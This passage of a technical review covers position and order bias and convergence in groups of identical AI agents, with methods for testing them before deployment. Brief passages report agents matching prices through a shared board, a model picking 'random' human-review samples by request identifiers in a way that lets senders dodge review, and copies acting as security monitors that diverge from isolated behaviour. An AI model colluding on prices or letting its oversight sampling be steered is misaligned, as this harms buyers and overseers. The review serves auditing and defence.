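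A small difference in price usually outweighed the order. For the models that responded strongly to price, first place was worth a premium of at most 3.2%. It was worth 14.0% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Amazon's Nova Micro and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which hardly reacted to price.

Some models choose by position even when the options clearly differ. For *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels with different prices, star ratings and reviews, and presented every choice in both orders. Five small open models took the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time. Kireyev points out that anyone who controls the order of the listings controls these models' bookings. Alibaba's Qwen3 models mostly favored the second hotel, taking the first about 20% of the time. More capable models generally based their choices more consistently on price and quality.

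### A mock shop with eight products

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each looked at a screenshot of the page and bought one product. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, and fitted a statistical model to the choices. The table shows the share of purchases that their published estimates imply for each position when the products are otherwise identical. An even split would give each position 12.5%.

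| Model | Best place | Share | Worst place | Share | Whole top row |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% | 59% |

If 1,000 copies of Claude Sonnet 4 saw the same page, the product in the best place would sell about 270 units and the one in the worst about 34. These totals are projected from single choices, because the experiment did not test groups of agents shopping at once. The best place depends on the model. The top left corner gets 37% of GPT-4.1's purchases but slightly less than an even share of Claude's.

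Allouah and colleagues also found that a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could raise its price without losing sales by 113% when the shopper was Claude, 91% when it was GPT-4.1 and 17% when it was Gemini. These increases are far larger than the 3.2% in Buecheler and colleagues' audit. The two studies used different models, but the difference in products probably matters too. In the audit, the products were alike except for price and one sentence, so the better deal was obvious. In the mock shop, they also differed in brand, rating and number of reviews, and a price difference was less decisive.

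Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference to Claude or GPT-4.1 and only weakened the effect in Gemini. The effects also persisted when the agents received the products as a plain text list instead of a screenshot, so page layout was not the only cause.

The researchers used the same shop to estimate market share, meaning the share of sales each product would have if every shopper used the same model. Claude chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands had no sales. The researchers shuffled product positions in these runs, so the differences come from the models' product preferences, not from the order.

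During the study, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, which changed the model's position and product preferences. The preview slightly favoured the bottom row, with about 48% of purchases going to the top row when products were otherwise equal. With the official release, the top row's share rose to about 64%. The best-selling office lamp and toilet paper also changed, and one Fitbit watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, although the catalogue was the same. If many shoppers use the same model, an update could shift all their purchases at once.

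In these experiments, a program set the order at random, but a real platform can sell the best places. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a platform that learned how much weight to give sellers' payments when ranking products, while the sellers learned how aggressively to word their descriptions. The buyers' benefit, measured as quality minus price, fell by 37% compared with honest ranking and honest descriptions, and by 29% when position was the agents' only bias.

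Affonso ran this simulation with a formula rather than a language model. In the formula, position mattered eight to ten times as much as the differences in quality and price, a ratio based on the mock-shop results. The harm would be smaller if a small discount could outweigh position, as it did for most models in the audit.

### The first offer

Order can also mean the sequence in which offers arrive. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which some agents acted for customers and others for restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, messaged them, received offers and paid for one.

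The order of the search results mattered little for most models. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often when the three businesses listed were identical. But the small model Qwen3-4B picked the third business 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took it. The models almost never accepted the third offer. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed, although the smallest gap they report is 60% against 13%, or about 4.5-fold.

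Both results make sense if the agents contacted several businesses and took the first acceptable reply, whatever the order of the search results. A business with a fast system would then come first for nearly every customer, so its advantage would not average out as it does when a program shuffles a list. A platform could wait until several offers have arrived and show them together in random order, which would at least give the agents a chance to compare them.

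The acceptance rates do not measure how much worse an early offer could be and still win. In another test, the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, and customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more results contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted a poor early offer. But most agents contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many they saw, so early acceptance may explain only part of the loss.

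An early offer can also influence agents that do not accept it. In the trading experiments of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first agent's opening price varied widely from run to run. Opening offers from the other side of the market then clustered around that price, although those agents could have started anywhere. One agent's partly random choice could therefore shift the starting point for a whole market.

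### Crowding onto one carrier

Shuffling removes the advantage of a position, but not a preference for the option itself. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), who also ran the experiments with shared identifiers, had 50 agents hire trucks from 20 carriers for 30 simulated days. Each day went as follows:

1. Each agent received a load to ship and a list of carriers with their prices, customer ratings and capacities. The program shuffled the list for every prompt.
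2. The agent ranked its three favourite carriers.
3. The program offered the load to the first choice, then to the second and third if the earlier ones were full. If all three were full, the load went unserved and the shipper paid a penalty.
4. Carriers with more requests than capacity raised their prices for the next day, and those with spare capacity lowered them.

On the first day, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. Each carrier had room for only about two to four average loads a day, so most of these requests had to go elsewhere.

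The agents in the main runs were copies of GPT-5.4 mini. When Ezaki and colleagues gave the same set of carriers to agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, those agents had the same favourite. The favourite varied between sets, and in one set it was the cheapest of the highly reliable established carriers. Position cannot explain this agreement, and neither can copying, because the agents had not seen one another's choices. They had the same information about the carriers and mostly judged it the same way, even though the researchers had given them five different priorities, such as cost or reliability.

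#### Capacity limits and prices

The crowding did not last. The three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on the first day but only 42% of recent first choices by the end of the month. Random choice would give them about 18%. In one run, the original favourite's share fell from 74% to about 12% as its price rose to the maximum allowed. New carriers without ratings got work because the popular ones were full or expensive. As choices spread out, the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 and shippers' average benefit halved.

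To separate the effects of capacity and price, Ezaki and colleagues slowed the price changes to a half and then a fifth of the normal rate. The favourite then lost customers more slowly, and its average share on the second day was 41% at the slowest rate and 23% at the normal rate. But by day 30, its share was between 15% and 17% at every rate. They conclude that the capacity limits spread the demand and that congestion pricing (higher prices for crowded carriers) determined how fast it spread.

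The first half of that conclusion is less certain, because prices still changed noticeably at the slowest rate. At that rate, a carrier with requests for eight times its capacity would raise its price by 14% in a day. Runs with fixed prices would better test what capacity limits do on their own.

The market stayed more concentrated in some runs than in others, mostly because the sets of carriers differed. The researchers tested ten sets, each with three kinds of rating, and the choice of set explained 76% of the variation. They did not repeat any run under identical conditions, so the role of chance is unclear. In the music experiments, by contrast, worlds with the same songs and the same model ended up with different favourites.

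#### What reduced the crowding

Showing every agent the carriers in the same fixed order had no detectable effect on the final concentration. The carriers differed in price, rating and capacity, so this fits the audit's finding that a small price difference can outweigh position. Only five runs used a fixed order, so a modest effect is still possible.

Mixing agents from the three companies did not clearly help either, unsurprisingly, since they shared a favourite. But showing each agent a random selection of carriers reduced crowding among the GPT agents. The top three carriers' final share was at most 31% when each agent saw ten or fewer carriers, compared with 43% when each saw all 20.

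The most effective change was to show agents how much capacity each carrier had left when they chose. This lowered the top three carriers' final share from 46% to 29% and roughly doubled the shippers' average benefit. Agents chose one after another during the day, so each could see the effect of earlier bookings and avoid full carriers. The updated figures gave the copies different information, which they usually don't have when they choose without communicating.

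### Evidence from deployed systems

All the results so far come from controlled tests or simulations. There is much less evidence from systems in ordinary use, and none of it isolates an order effect on a group of identical models.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports on models that the company has built into working agents, but the experiments took place in its own test environments. In one, 30 agents running the same model started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents sharing a job queue with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

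Agents selling the same product also matched one another's prices to the penny when they could communicate only through a public price board. Matching prices requires seeing what others do, whereas the shared branch name could have come from the model alone. Both are group outcomes, but neither is an order effect, because the agents did not choose from ordered lists. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

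#### Shopping agents

People already use AI to shop. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) cite an Adobe report that visits to US retail sites from generative AI tools rose by 693% between the 2024 and 2025 holiday seasons, though from a modest base. They distinguish assistants that recommend a few products from agents that select one. In both cases, they assume that the customer still approves the purchase, and so can reject a product that the AI chose because of where it was listed.

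Traffic figures do not show which products the agents picked. *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* (Manic, 2026) gives more direct evidence from a test in which three Claude models made 1,980 choices from the same 20 real products. Each model had a different favourite. In an investment firm's tests, when one agent picked a product, at least one other agent picked it too 73% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds*. Both results can be true because agents can choose from the same few products and still differ on which they pick most often. Neither test used sales data, so the effect of list order on agents' actual purchases is still unknown.

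#### Moltbook

The largest public record of agents interacting comes from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) counts 2.19 million posts by 172,737 agents over 60 days.

Attention on the site is extremely uneven. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) measured this over the first 12 days in *Let There Be Claws*, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one member has nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.60 for posts and 0.99 for upvotes. Accounts that joined early received many more upvotes than later ones. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that the median post received no upvotes, while the most popular received 7,858, and that votes did not reflect quality.

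Moltbook ranks posts by score, so an early lead could move a post higher and win it more votes. But early accounts also had more time to collect votes, and Price and colleagues had not yet corrected for this when they compared early accounts with later ones. Good posts, coordinated promotion and human involvement could also produce uneven votes. More popular posts also appear higher, as songs did in the ranked lists of the music experiments, and no one has randomised the order on Moltbook to separate the effects of popularity and position.

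Other studies disagree about how much the agents influence one another. *MoltNet* (2026) found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and that early hostile posts led to more conflict in later replies. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents ignored feedback and that no lasting influencers or site-wide trending posts emerged, which counts against the simple idea that early leaders stay ahead. But the studies measured different things, and agents could post more after upvotes without changing what they write about.

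It is also unclear how much of the activity on the site is the agents' own. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) notes that people write the agents' instructions and can intervene directly. Price and colleagues add that the site verified accounts poorly, so some "agents" may have been people. Agents can also run on different models, so the site is a poor test of how identical copies behave. Price and colleagues' data give each post's total votes but not who cast them, so they cannot show whether copies of one model voted alike or whether agents favoured the posts at the top of their feeds.

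## Tests for asymmetries before deployment

A developer who plans to run many copies of one model can look for biases before deploying them, whereas public records such as Moltbook's come too late to prevent harm. The test that needs the least compute compares two versions of a prompt, and the one that needs the most runs whole groups hundreds of times.

### Swapping the order of the options

With two options, the tester asks the question twice, putting a different option first each time. With k options there are k factorial orders, or 3,628,800 for ten options. The tester can use only k orders through cyclic permutation, which means repeatedly moving the first option to the end of the list until every option has been in every place once.

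Cyclic permutation can miss effects that depend on which options are adjacent, because most options keep the same neighbours throughout. For example, *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) found that Claude 3 Haiku was about a fifth less likely to choose the wrong answer most similar to the correct one when the two were not next to each other.

On a fixed budget, balancing the order seems to work better than repeating the question in one order. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-4 agreed with human judges 62.5% of the time with balanced orders and 60.9% with repeated answers at the same cost. For ChatGPT, the figures were 58.7% and 55.6%.

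However, averaging over the two orders can hide a model's habit of picking the first item, because each option still gets half the choices. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same product, paper or film. In the 27 runs with position records, the model picked the same position in both orders, rather than the same text, for a median of 40% of items, with a range of 8% to 84%. Leaving these items out changed the measured preference by 14.5 percentage points on average and by up to 42.

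The 40% figure probably overstates position bias, because the models usually answered only once in each order. A model that chose at random would also pick the same position twice for half of the items. But chance cannot explain the most extreme results, in which one model chose the second text nine times in ten and another chose the first text 92% of the time. Collecting several answers in each order, and reporting the two orders separately, would distinguish position bias from random choice.

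With three or more options, a model can choose each position equally often even when the order of the options determines its answer. Suppose a model picks the first item from the list A, B, C, the second from B, C, A and the third from C, A, B. It has chosen each position once, but its answers were A, C and B. In *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024) therefore measure both positional bias, which is uneven use of the positions, and permutation sensitivity, which is how much the answer changes with the order. When they evened out how often the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 used each label on a reading test, its permutation sensitivity fell only from 0.67 to 0.58.

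### Correcting for labels with PriDe

Asking every question in k orders multiplies the cost by k. Zheng and colleagues propose a cheaper method called PriDe:

1. Ask a small share of the questions, such as 5%, in all k cyclic orders.
2. For each label, average the logarithm of its probability over the orders. Each option has held each label once, so the effect of content is the same for every label.
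3. Apply softmax to these averages to get the model's prior, its preference for each label regardless of content, and average the priors over the questions.
4. Ask the remaining questions once, divide each label's probability by its prior, and rescale the results to add up to one.

For example, suppose a model answers A 80% of the time when A stands for option K, and 40% when A stands for option R. Averaging the log-odds gives the label A a prior of 62%. Correcting for this prior gives K a probability of 71% in both orders. With four options per question, and the prior estimated from 5% of the questions, PriDe needs about 1.15 calls per question instead of 4.

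The prior includes any position bias, because A is also listed first. The prior carried over reasonably well between subjects, although accuracy sometimes fell slightly when they were very different. Examples in the prompt can change it more. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA avoided C when the prompt had no examples but favoured C when it had five. An agent's memory also consists of examples, so a prior measured with an empty memory may be wrong once a group starts interacting.

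### Reading the probabilities

Counting answers is slow because halving the sampling error takes four times as many calls. Even the 10,000 first choices between Q and M left a margin of error of about one percentage point either way. If the provider exposes the scores of possible next tokens, the tester can calculate the probability of each answer from one call, as Flint and colleagues did for their simulations.

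Reading the model's probabilities directly removes sampling error, but other errors remain. Several token sequences can spell the same word, and rounding on a busy server can shift the scores slightly. If a model reasons before it answers, the probability depends on the reasoning it produced in that call, so the tester has to average over many calls again. Didenko and colleagues note that commercial services rarely expose the probabilities.

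Developers should also test the exact version of the model that they will deploy. Flint and colleagues ran the open models in a compressed form that stores each weight in four bits, which may produce somewhat different probabilities from the full-precision models.

### Swapping the names in memory

The relabelling test checks whether a model treats two names alike after it has seen other agents' choices. Let s be a memory state and s′ the same state with every K and R swapped. Symmetry requires

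P(K | s) = P(R | s′)

If L(s) is the log-odds of choosing K in state s, the size of the asymmetry is

b(s) = ½ [L(s) + L(s′)]

In a symmetric model the two terms cancel, so b is zero. If the model has a constant tilt h, b equals h in every state. For Llama 3.1 with Q and M, b reaches 0.96 for the pair of conflicting histories that contributed most to M's advantage.

The tester should also swap the names in the list of options, so that any position bias cancels too. In the earlier example of a model that nearly always takes the first name, the averaged choices gave M only 51%, but b equals the full preference of 0.2. Near 0% or 100%, a few answers can change the log-odds a lot, so this calculation works best with exact probabilities.

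With more than two names, symmetry must hold for every way of rearranging them. Any rearrangement can be made from swaps between neighbouring names in a fixed list, so a test with ten names only needs to check nine swaps in every state.

But ten names and a memory of five rounds give too many states to check them all. The tester can choose among them as follows:

1. Run a few pilot groups and record every memory state that occurs. In 15 population rounds, 24 copies produce 720 records.
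2. Treat states that differ only in their names as one pattern. This reduces the ten billion full memories to 115,975 patterns, most of which will rarely or never occur.
3. Rank the patterns by frequency times p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the likeliest name. A small bias changes choices most in patterns that are both common and close to even.
4. Add the states in which a copy has seen only one name, because a difference in how often copies abandon each name can decide whether an agreement lasts.
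5. Test the top of this list with different names in each pattern, plus a random sample of the remaining recorded states to look for biases that the ranking missed.

The relabelling test detects biased responses, but it is not enough to predict which option a group will agree on, because the bias can change direction as memories fill, as it did in Llama 3.1. To find out which bias prevails, the tester can run a simulation with the measured probabilities or run live groups.

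### Sending the same prompt twice

To check whether copies respond to the same details in their prompts, the tester sends each of many realistic prompts to two copies and counts how often the answers match. If the copies choose independently between two options, and pick the first with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected agreement is

E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If both copies choose each option at the same overall rate, the correlation between their choices is (A − E)/(1 − E), where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected if they chose independently. In Ezaki and colleagues' participation task, E was about 50% and GPT-6 Sol's copies agreed 92% of the time. That gives a correlation of about 0.84, close to the one in its groups with a shared identifier.

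Checking only the average rate would miss such a correlation. Ezaki and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Sol to choose about 1% of customer requests at random for human review. In one batch it chose 9 of 1,008, close to the target. In a second batch it chose 17, all among the 18 requests whose identifiers had values in the lowest 1%. Copies that saw the same requests would probably choose nearly the same ones, and a sender who controlled the identifiers could avoid review.

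The prompts have to vary in the same ways as real ones, because the test cannot detect a response to a timestamp that never changes. The tester should also calculate E separately for each order of the options, or two copies that both take the first item will appear to share some other cue. If a model gives the same answer to every prompt, A and E are both 100%, and the test shows no correlation even though all the copies will act alike.

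### Pilot groups

A pilot runs the planned group many times, each time starting with empty memories and new random draws. Each run counts as one observation, however many copies it includes, because the answers in a unanimous group are in effect perfectly correlated.

Running several group sizes shows how the favoured option's share of wins, P, grows with the number of agents, N. The tester can fit two curves from the theory. For a constant tilt under copying, as in Tanaka's model, and for an early lead that reinforces itself, they are

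ln[P/(1 − P)] = cN and Φ⁻¹(P) = c√N

where c is a constant to fit and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If an option wins 60% of runs with 8 agents, the curves predict the following:

| Agents | Constant tilt | Self-reinforcement |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 60% | 60% |
| 32 | 84% | 69% |
| 128 | 99.8% | 84% |

Widely spaced group sizes distinguish the curves best. If the 60% were exact, 30 runs with 128 agents would usually be enough to distinguish them, because under self-reinforcement the option would win all 30 less than 1% of the time. Tanaka's five runs per size would be too few to measure a share of wins.

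Neither curve allows for a reversal. For Llama 3.1 with "straight" and "gay", a pilot with two to five agents would have predicted the wrong word. The pilot should therefore include the planned group size or, if that is too expensive, a simulation of it. It should also pair the agents as the real system will, since fixed neighbours can change which word wins.

### How far fixes carry over

M won every run of Llama 3.1 even when the list was shuffled for each agent. In Jeong and colleagues' test of Claude 3 Haiku, hiding the labels and shuffling the options removed about 90% of the unevenness in its choices. But accuracy fell from 68% to 24%, about what guessing would give with four options, so the choices may have evened out only because the model could no longer do the task.

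Neutral-looking labels do not reliably prevent bias either, as Flint Ashery and colleagues' results with letters and random strings showed. Zheng and colleagues measured a bias of 5.5 percentage points in GPT-3.5's exam answers when the options were labelled A, B, C and D. The bias was 3.8 points with numbers, 6.8 with lower-case letters and 8.1 with capitals in brackets. When they told the model that the options were in random order, it was 6.1.

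If the labels only stand for the real options, a program can randomly assign the labels to the options at the start of each run. Each option then wins half of the runs on average, even if the groups always choose the same label. This holds for any model, but only if nothing else in the prompt distinguishes the options.

When copies should choose differently, giving each one a private random number works well if the prompt states a target probability. In Ezaki and colleagues' review task, four models followed the number in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. Only six of the numbers should have led to a review, so there is little evidence on how the models handle such rare events. When the models were forbidden to use identifiers but given no random number, all four stopped selecting any requests. A developer can avoid depending on the model by making the random selection in ordinary code.

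A bias measured with one prompt may not carry over to another. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models choices between two defensible actions and varied the role and topic. They also tested 11 of the models in two languages and at two temperatures. The ranking of the models stayed broadly the same, but their scores sometimes moved by more than a fifth of the scale.

### When the model changes

A model update can make an audit out of date. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, an update reversed Gemini 2.5 Flash's row preference, so a correction for the old preference would have made the new one worse.

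Users may not notice when the model behind a name changes. Of the six models that Ezaki and colleagues tested, only GPT-5.4 mini had a dated version in its name, so the other five could change while keeping the same names.

Testers can detect a change by saving the test prompts and sending them again later, but only if they know how much results vary when nothing has changed. When Ezaki and colleagues repeated their unchanged group prompts in a later study, 91% to 96% of the answers were the same. In Żatuchin's data, GPT-3.5 chose the first item 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another on the same day. The number of invalid answers also differed greatly between runs of that test, so testers should record invalid answers instead of just discarding them.

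### A test plan for choosing between two suppliers

Suppose a company plans to run a separate group of 100 copies for each client. Copies repeatedly meet in random pairs, where each proposes one of two equally good suppliers, K or R, and each copy sees its last five rounds. The company wants each supplier to win between 40% and 60% of the groups. It fixes this range, the model version, the temperature and the prompt before testing. The table assumes that groups agree within 15 rounds, so each copy makes 30 choices.

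| Test | What to run | Model calls |
|---|---|---:|
| Order swap | 500 first choices in each order | 1,000 |
| Repeated prompts | 200 realistic prompts, each sent twice | 400 |
| Relabelling | Probabilities for all 1,365 memory states in both orders | 2,730 |
| Simulation | 1,000 runs each with 8, 32, 100 and 1,000 agents | 0 |
| Live pilot | 100 runs each with 8, 32 and 100 agents | 420,000 |

The first two tests check whether the models have a position bias, strongly prefer one name, or respond to details such as client numbers. The company should fix any large effect before running the later tests, because changing the prompt afterward would invalidate their results.

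If the provider hides the probabilities, the company can use the selection procedure to choose 20 pairs of mirrored states and collect 200 answers to each state in each order. This takes 16,000 calls and would detect a ten-point difference in a near-even pair about 80% of the time. At the usual 5% significance level, one of the 20 pairs will look biased by chance on average, so the company should retest any pair that looks biased with new answers.

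If the simulation puts K's share with 100 agents well outside the range, the company can skip the full pilot and change the design. If the share is inside the range, the company can check the simulation with 20 to 50 live runs at each size, the numbers that Flint and colleagues used. Without a simulation, the company needs the full pilot, and even 100 runs with 50 wins would leave K's share uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

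If K wins too often, the program can choose at random, for each client, which supplier is called K. The prompt must then leave out the suppliers' real names and anything else that identifies them. If the copies need that information, the relabelling test has to swap it along with the names.

The company should save the 2,730 probabilities and measure them again after any change to the model, the prompt or the temperature, and at regular intervals in case the provider changes the model without notice. If b in a common memory state has changed by more than it varies between two measurements on the same day, the company should repeat the simulation and the live runs.

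## What a small sample can rule out

Suppose the company with two suppliers collects its 1,000 first choices and gets 500 for K and 500 for R. A model that picks K 53% of the time could plausibly have produced the same result. In a self-reinforcing group of 100 copies, that first-choice bias would let K win up to 73% of runs, above the company's limit of 60%.

"No significant bias" means only that any bias is too small for the test to detect. The smallest bias it can detect depends on the number of trials, the size of the group and how the copies learn from one another.

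### The margin of error

In n independent choices between two options, the share that goes to one option varies by chance with a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√n. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true probability, so the margin of error is

1.96 × 0.5/√n = 0.98/√n

The table applies this margin to the theoretical cases for 24 agents. Each row assumes that the test came out exactly even and that the true bias is as large as the margin allows. The last four columns give the favoured option's chance of winning. These figures, and the others in this section without a named source, were calculated for this reference.

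| First choices tested | Margin (points) | Copying, bias in first choices only | Self-reinforcing, bias in first choices only | Tilt in every message, α = 0.5 | Tilt in every message, α = 0.2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 9.8 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 100,000 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

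The tilt columns use the corrected exponent, Nh(1 − α)/α. For 10,000 choices, Tanaka's original formula gives 0.72 at α = 1 and 0.99 at α = 0.2. The 0.72 is not a real limit, because the tilt stops working at α = 1, where the true chance is about 0.51.

An even result in 10,000 trials therefore shows that the favoured option's chance of winning is near one half only if the bias affects first choices alone. If the same bias acts on every message and the copies learn slowly, the favoured option could still win 98% of runs. First choices contain no information about α, so the test cannot show which column applies.

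In the Q-and-M experiment, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, with a 95% interval from 49.8% to 51.8%. If the bias affected only first choices, even a rate of 51.8% would lead M to win just 52% of runs under copying and 57% under self-reinforcement, far too few to explain why it won all 40. M also won all 40 runs with Llama 3, where the interval runs from 47.3% to 50.1%, so M can hardly have had any lead in first choices. The samples Flint Ashery and colleagues collected therefore show that a bias in first choices alone did not decide these runs, though they were too small to show that the copies were unbiased.

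Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, ran a donation game in which agents decided whether to give to a partner after reading how many participants had reported that partner for keeping a donation. The stated size of the population made no detectable difference, but Wu and Xiao say this does not prove the agents ignored the population size. With 24 decisions per condition, the margin of error for a single condition is 20 percentage points.

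### How many trials a larger group requires

The company wants neither supplier to win more than 60% of groups. To find the number of first choices, n, that it must test, we can work out the largest bias e that keeps the favored supplier's chance of winning at or below 60%, then set the margin 0.98/√n equal to e.

If the models copy each other and the bias affects only their first choices, the favored option wins with probability 1/2 + e, so e can be as large as 0.1. Establishing that limit takes 96 trials, whatever the size of the group.

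Under self-reinforcement, the chance is about Φ(2e√N), which stays below 0.6 as long as 2e√N is below 0.253. The limit on e therefore shrinks with √N, and the number of trials grows in proportion to the group:

n ≈ 60N

With a tilt in every message, the exponent Nh(1 − α)/α must stay below ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. For a small bias, h is about 4e, so the limit on e shrinks with N itself, and the number of trials grows with its square:

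n ≈ 93N² × [(1 − α)/α]²

| Agents | Copying, first choices only | Self-reinforcing, first choices only | Tilt in every message, α = 0.5 | Tilt in every message, α = 0.2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 96 | 480 | 6,000 | 96,000 |
| 24 | 96 | 1,400 | 54,000 | 860,000 |
| 100 | 96 | 6,000 | 930,000 | 15 million |
| 1,000 | 96 | 60,000 | 93 million | 1.5 billion |

Allowing for chance in the opening rounds of the naming game lowers the self-reinforcing figures to about a third of their size. But all the figures assume an exactly even test result, which an unbiased model rarely produces. To give an unbiased model an 80% chance of passing, the company would need about 2.7 times as many trials.

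Counting answers cannot realistically rule out a persistent bias in a group of 1,000. If the provider exposes the model's probabilities, reading them directly avoids the sampling error. The tester then has to decide how small a bias can be treated as zero.

### What a neutrality cutoff allows

Flint and colleagues count a model as neutral if its choices are within a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.005 of an even split. For two options with probabilities 1/2 + e and 1/2 − e, this distance is about e/√2 with natural logarithms and e/√(2 ln 2) with base 2. The cutoff is therefore at e = 0.0071 or e = 0.0059, so a model can pick one word up to about 50.7% or 50.6% of the time and still count as neutral.

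The distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Anyone who mistakenly applied the same cutoff to the divergence would accept a split of about 60 to 40.

A gap of 0.7 points makes little difference to a single copy. The table shows how often the favoured word could win in a group if the bias were at the cutoff of e = 0.0071.

| Agents | Self-reinforcing, first choices only | Tilt in every message, α = 0.5 |
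|---:|---:|---:|
| 24 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

A fixed cutoff for single copies is therefore too loose for large groups. In a self-reinforcing group of 10,000, the cutoff would have to be about six times stricter to keep any option's chance of winning below 60%.

Even so, the loose cutoff does not explain the main result for neutral copies. Groups of ten GPT-4o copies settled on "African" rather than "White" in 72% of simulated runs. A first-choice bias at the cutoff would produce that outcome in only 52% of runs under self-reinforcement, which fits this pair better than a constant tilt. Most of the groups' preference must therefore come from how the copies respond to their memories.

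The cutoff and the significance test can also give different results. If Llama 3.1's true probability of picking M were exactly the measured 50.8%, the model would narrowly fail the cutoff, although Flint Ashery and colleagues classified it as unbiased based on a test of 10,000 choices.

### Why more first choices do not help

Even a perfect measurement of first choices does not determine which letter a group will agree on. Suppose a model picks M first exactly half the time and its groups always end on M. A second model could respond to every history as the first does, but with M and Q swapped throughout, so its first choices would also be even but its groups would always end on Q. A third model could treat the two letters symmetrically, so that it also picks M first half the time, but each letter wins half its runs.

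Wu and Xiao offer a useful way to think about this. They divide the effect of a social mechanism into the pathways by which it can reach a decision:

E(N) = Σ q_j(N) × Δ_j(N) + interactions

Here q_j is how often pathway j reaches a decision in a group of N, and Δ_j is how much it changes the decision when it does. In a naming game, q_j could be how often a memory state occurs and Δ_j the bias in that state. In the company's plan, each copy makes 30 choices and has an empty memory only for the first, so a test of first choices covers one choice in 30.

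*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) shows how much the other choices can matter. Twelve copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 acted as security monitors, and in each interaction two of them decided whether to escalate or dismiss an alert. The prompt rewarded matching decisions, and each copy remembered its last five interactions. Two of the alerts differed only in whether a minor record was missing or had arrived. Isolated copies dismissed these two alerts at rates 4.3 percentage points apart. In groups, the gap was 28 points in the opposite direction. The isolated gap nearly disappeared when "dismiss" was listed first.

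The tester could test memory states as well as first choices, but would then need to know how many to test. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves a minimum number of queries for a related problem, learning how a model treats different groups of people. This minimum applies even if the auditor chooses each query based on earlier answers and the model's owner hides nothing. It grows with the complexity of the patterns that the bias might follow.

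The same reasoning applies to memory states. If the bias in each of the 682 mirrored pairs could be anything, a tester who skips one pair cannot rule out a bias there. If the bias were the same in every state, the tester would have only one number to estimate. Assumptions about how the states are related reduce the number of tests needed, but the conclusion is only as reliable as those assumptions.

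*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) shows that a good guess about the pattern can reduce the number of queries an audit needs. Its method uses a second model to stand in for the audited one and help choose the queries. In two fairness audits, one on detecting hate speech and one on guessing people's professions, it needed about a tenth as many queries as ordinary sampling. The method works best when the stand-in resembles the audited model, so it could work less well for biases between arbitrary labels, where even the plain and chat versions of Llama 2 favoured different letters.

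### When a measured policy gives a valid bound

A simulation can estimate the group's odds from the probabilities for all 1,365 memory states. The estimate's reliability depends on how far the group starts from the boundary between the two basins of attraction, compared with how far errors in the probabilities could move that boundary.

In a self-reinforcing group, the strong word's share of wins is roughly Φ(D√N), where D measures the starting distance from the boundary. If errors could change D by as much as δ, the true share lies between

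Φ((D − δ)√N) and Φ((D + δ)√N)

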